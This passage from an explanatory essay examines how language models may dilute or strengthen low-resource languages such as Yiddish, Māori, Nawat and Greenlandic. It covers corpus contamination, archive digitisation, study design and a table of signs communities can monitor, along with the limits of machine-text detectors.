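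Everyone in the experiment wrote in English. The effect on a Sundanese writer could be larger if the model is weak in Sundanese and suggests phrases translated from English, or smaller if its suggestions are so clumsy that she ignores them. If she accepts the suggestions, she publishes a half machine-written text under her own name, and a later developer will probably treat it as native writing.

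### Tools that add to a language

Machines can also increase the amount of native text. Katz and colleagues built a cleaner Yiddish collection of 915 million words. About 723 million of those words came from more than 12,000 books in the Yiddish Book Center's digital library, after a program called Jochre 3 had converted scans of the pages into text. The books contain more than twice as many words as the whole Yiddish part of mC4, including its bad pages.

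After further training on this collection and some English, the same Llama model used Hebrew-origin words for 4.7% of content words, much closer to the native 6.2%. Adding text in related languages such as German and Hebrew brought no consistent benefit, so more transfer did not repair the damage as training on the archive had. The resulting model may mostly help scholars who search Holocaust testimonies and old newspapers. Katz and colleagues did not test whether it helps anyone speak Yiddish.

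Te Hiku's transcription of the Māori radio archive it controls could help in a similar way. Transcripts also let teachers search the recordings. But accurate transcription doesn't show that learners make progress, and the North American teachers who thought learning apps useful were giving an opinion, not test results. A trial of a teaching tool would need to compare similar classes with and without it, then test whether pupils could hold a conversation with a fluent speaker. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* reviews attempts to revive Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut with AI, and treats control of the data as a recurring problem.

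New writing by speakers improves the proportions in the illustration the most. The Wikipedia in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator and was inactive for much of that time. A group revived it with training and community events, and it became an official edition in January 2026, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). The case suggests that the Greenlandic edition could return if enough Greenlanders wanted it, and that organisers may matter more than software.

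### Whether people use the language more or less

These studies measured web pages, short pieces of English and the quality of a model's output. None followed a language's speakers before and after a model began supporting it, so they don't show whether people then use the language more or less.

King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) describes a study of Wikipedia page views in 12 languages, six of them in places where ChatGPT was available. Views did not fall after ChatGPT's release, but they grew more slowly where people could use it. This is only weak evidence about use of the language, because someone who reads fewer articles may still write just as much.

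Other pressures also make it hard to isolate a model's effect. Eurac Research's *Greenland* explains that many Greenlanders study in Denmark, where universities use Danish and English, and that legal documents in Greenland are often only in Danish. If young Greenlanders wrote less Greenlandic in five years, a chatbot would be one of several possible causes.

Because companies add languages at different times, researchers could run a better study by comparing how much speakers write in a newly supported language with how much they write in similar languages that are not yet supported. They would have to exclude machine-made text, because the number of pages will rise after a launch even if speakers write no more than before. For languages that are mainly spoken, such as Susu, researchers would need to ask families which language they use at home and with children.

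### What to watch

A community or developer can monitor several signs without waiting for such a study. They should take the first measurements before launch, as a baseline for later ones.

| Sign | How to check it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machine-made pages | Speakers read a random sample of recent web text | Good machine text passes as native |
| Distinctive words and expressions | Count them in older native text, new pages and the model's output | Subjects differ, and languages change anyway |
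| Variety in people's writing | Compare pieces by people who write with and without suggestions | Small groups give unreliable results |
| People who write regularly | Count active writers on forums, news sites and Wikipedia | Misses speech and private messages |
| Correction of translations | Check how much speakers change before publishing | One changed word may count as an edit |
| Spending on new native material | Compare budgets before and after the launch | Budgets also change for other reasons |

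The second row matters because ordinary quality scores can miss the loss. In the Yiddish experiment, a translation's standard automatic score was only weakly related to whether it kept the Hebrew-origin words. Speakers should choose what to count, since an outsider may not know which expressions make a text sound native. The last row addresses the worry that successful transfer will discourage collection.

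Automatic detectors are a poor substitute for readers. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that they often fail on subjects and translation systems they were not trained on, particularly in low-resource languages. Mistakes also matter more when there is little text. Suppose a detector checks the 5,000 pages in the earlier illustration, catches 80% of the machine-made pages and wrongly rejects 20% of the native ones. The machine share falls from 60% to 27%, but speakers lose 400 of their 2,000 pages. Jarvis and colleagues warn that the rejected text is likely to be the most unusual, such as dialect or words that a group has given a new meaning.

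A sample of 200 pages gives a rough estimate. If speakers judge 60 of them to be machine-made, the true share is probably between 24% and 36%. A single administrator did this kind of checking for the Greenlandic Wikipedia, so a developer who adds a language should pay several speakers to do it every year.
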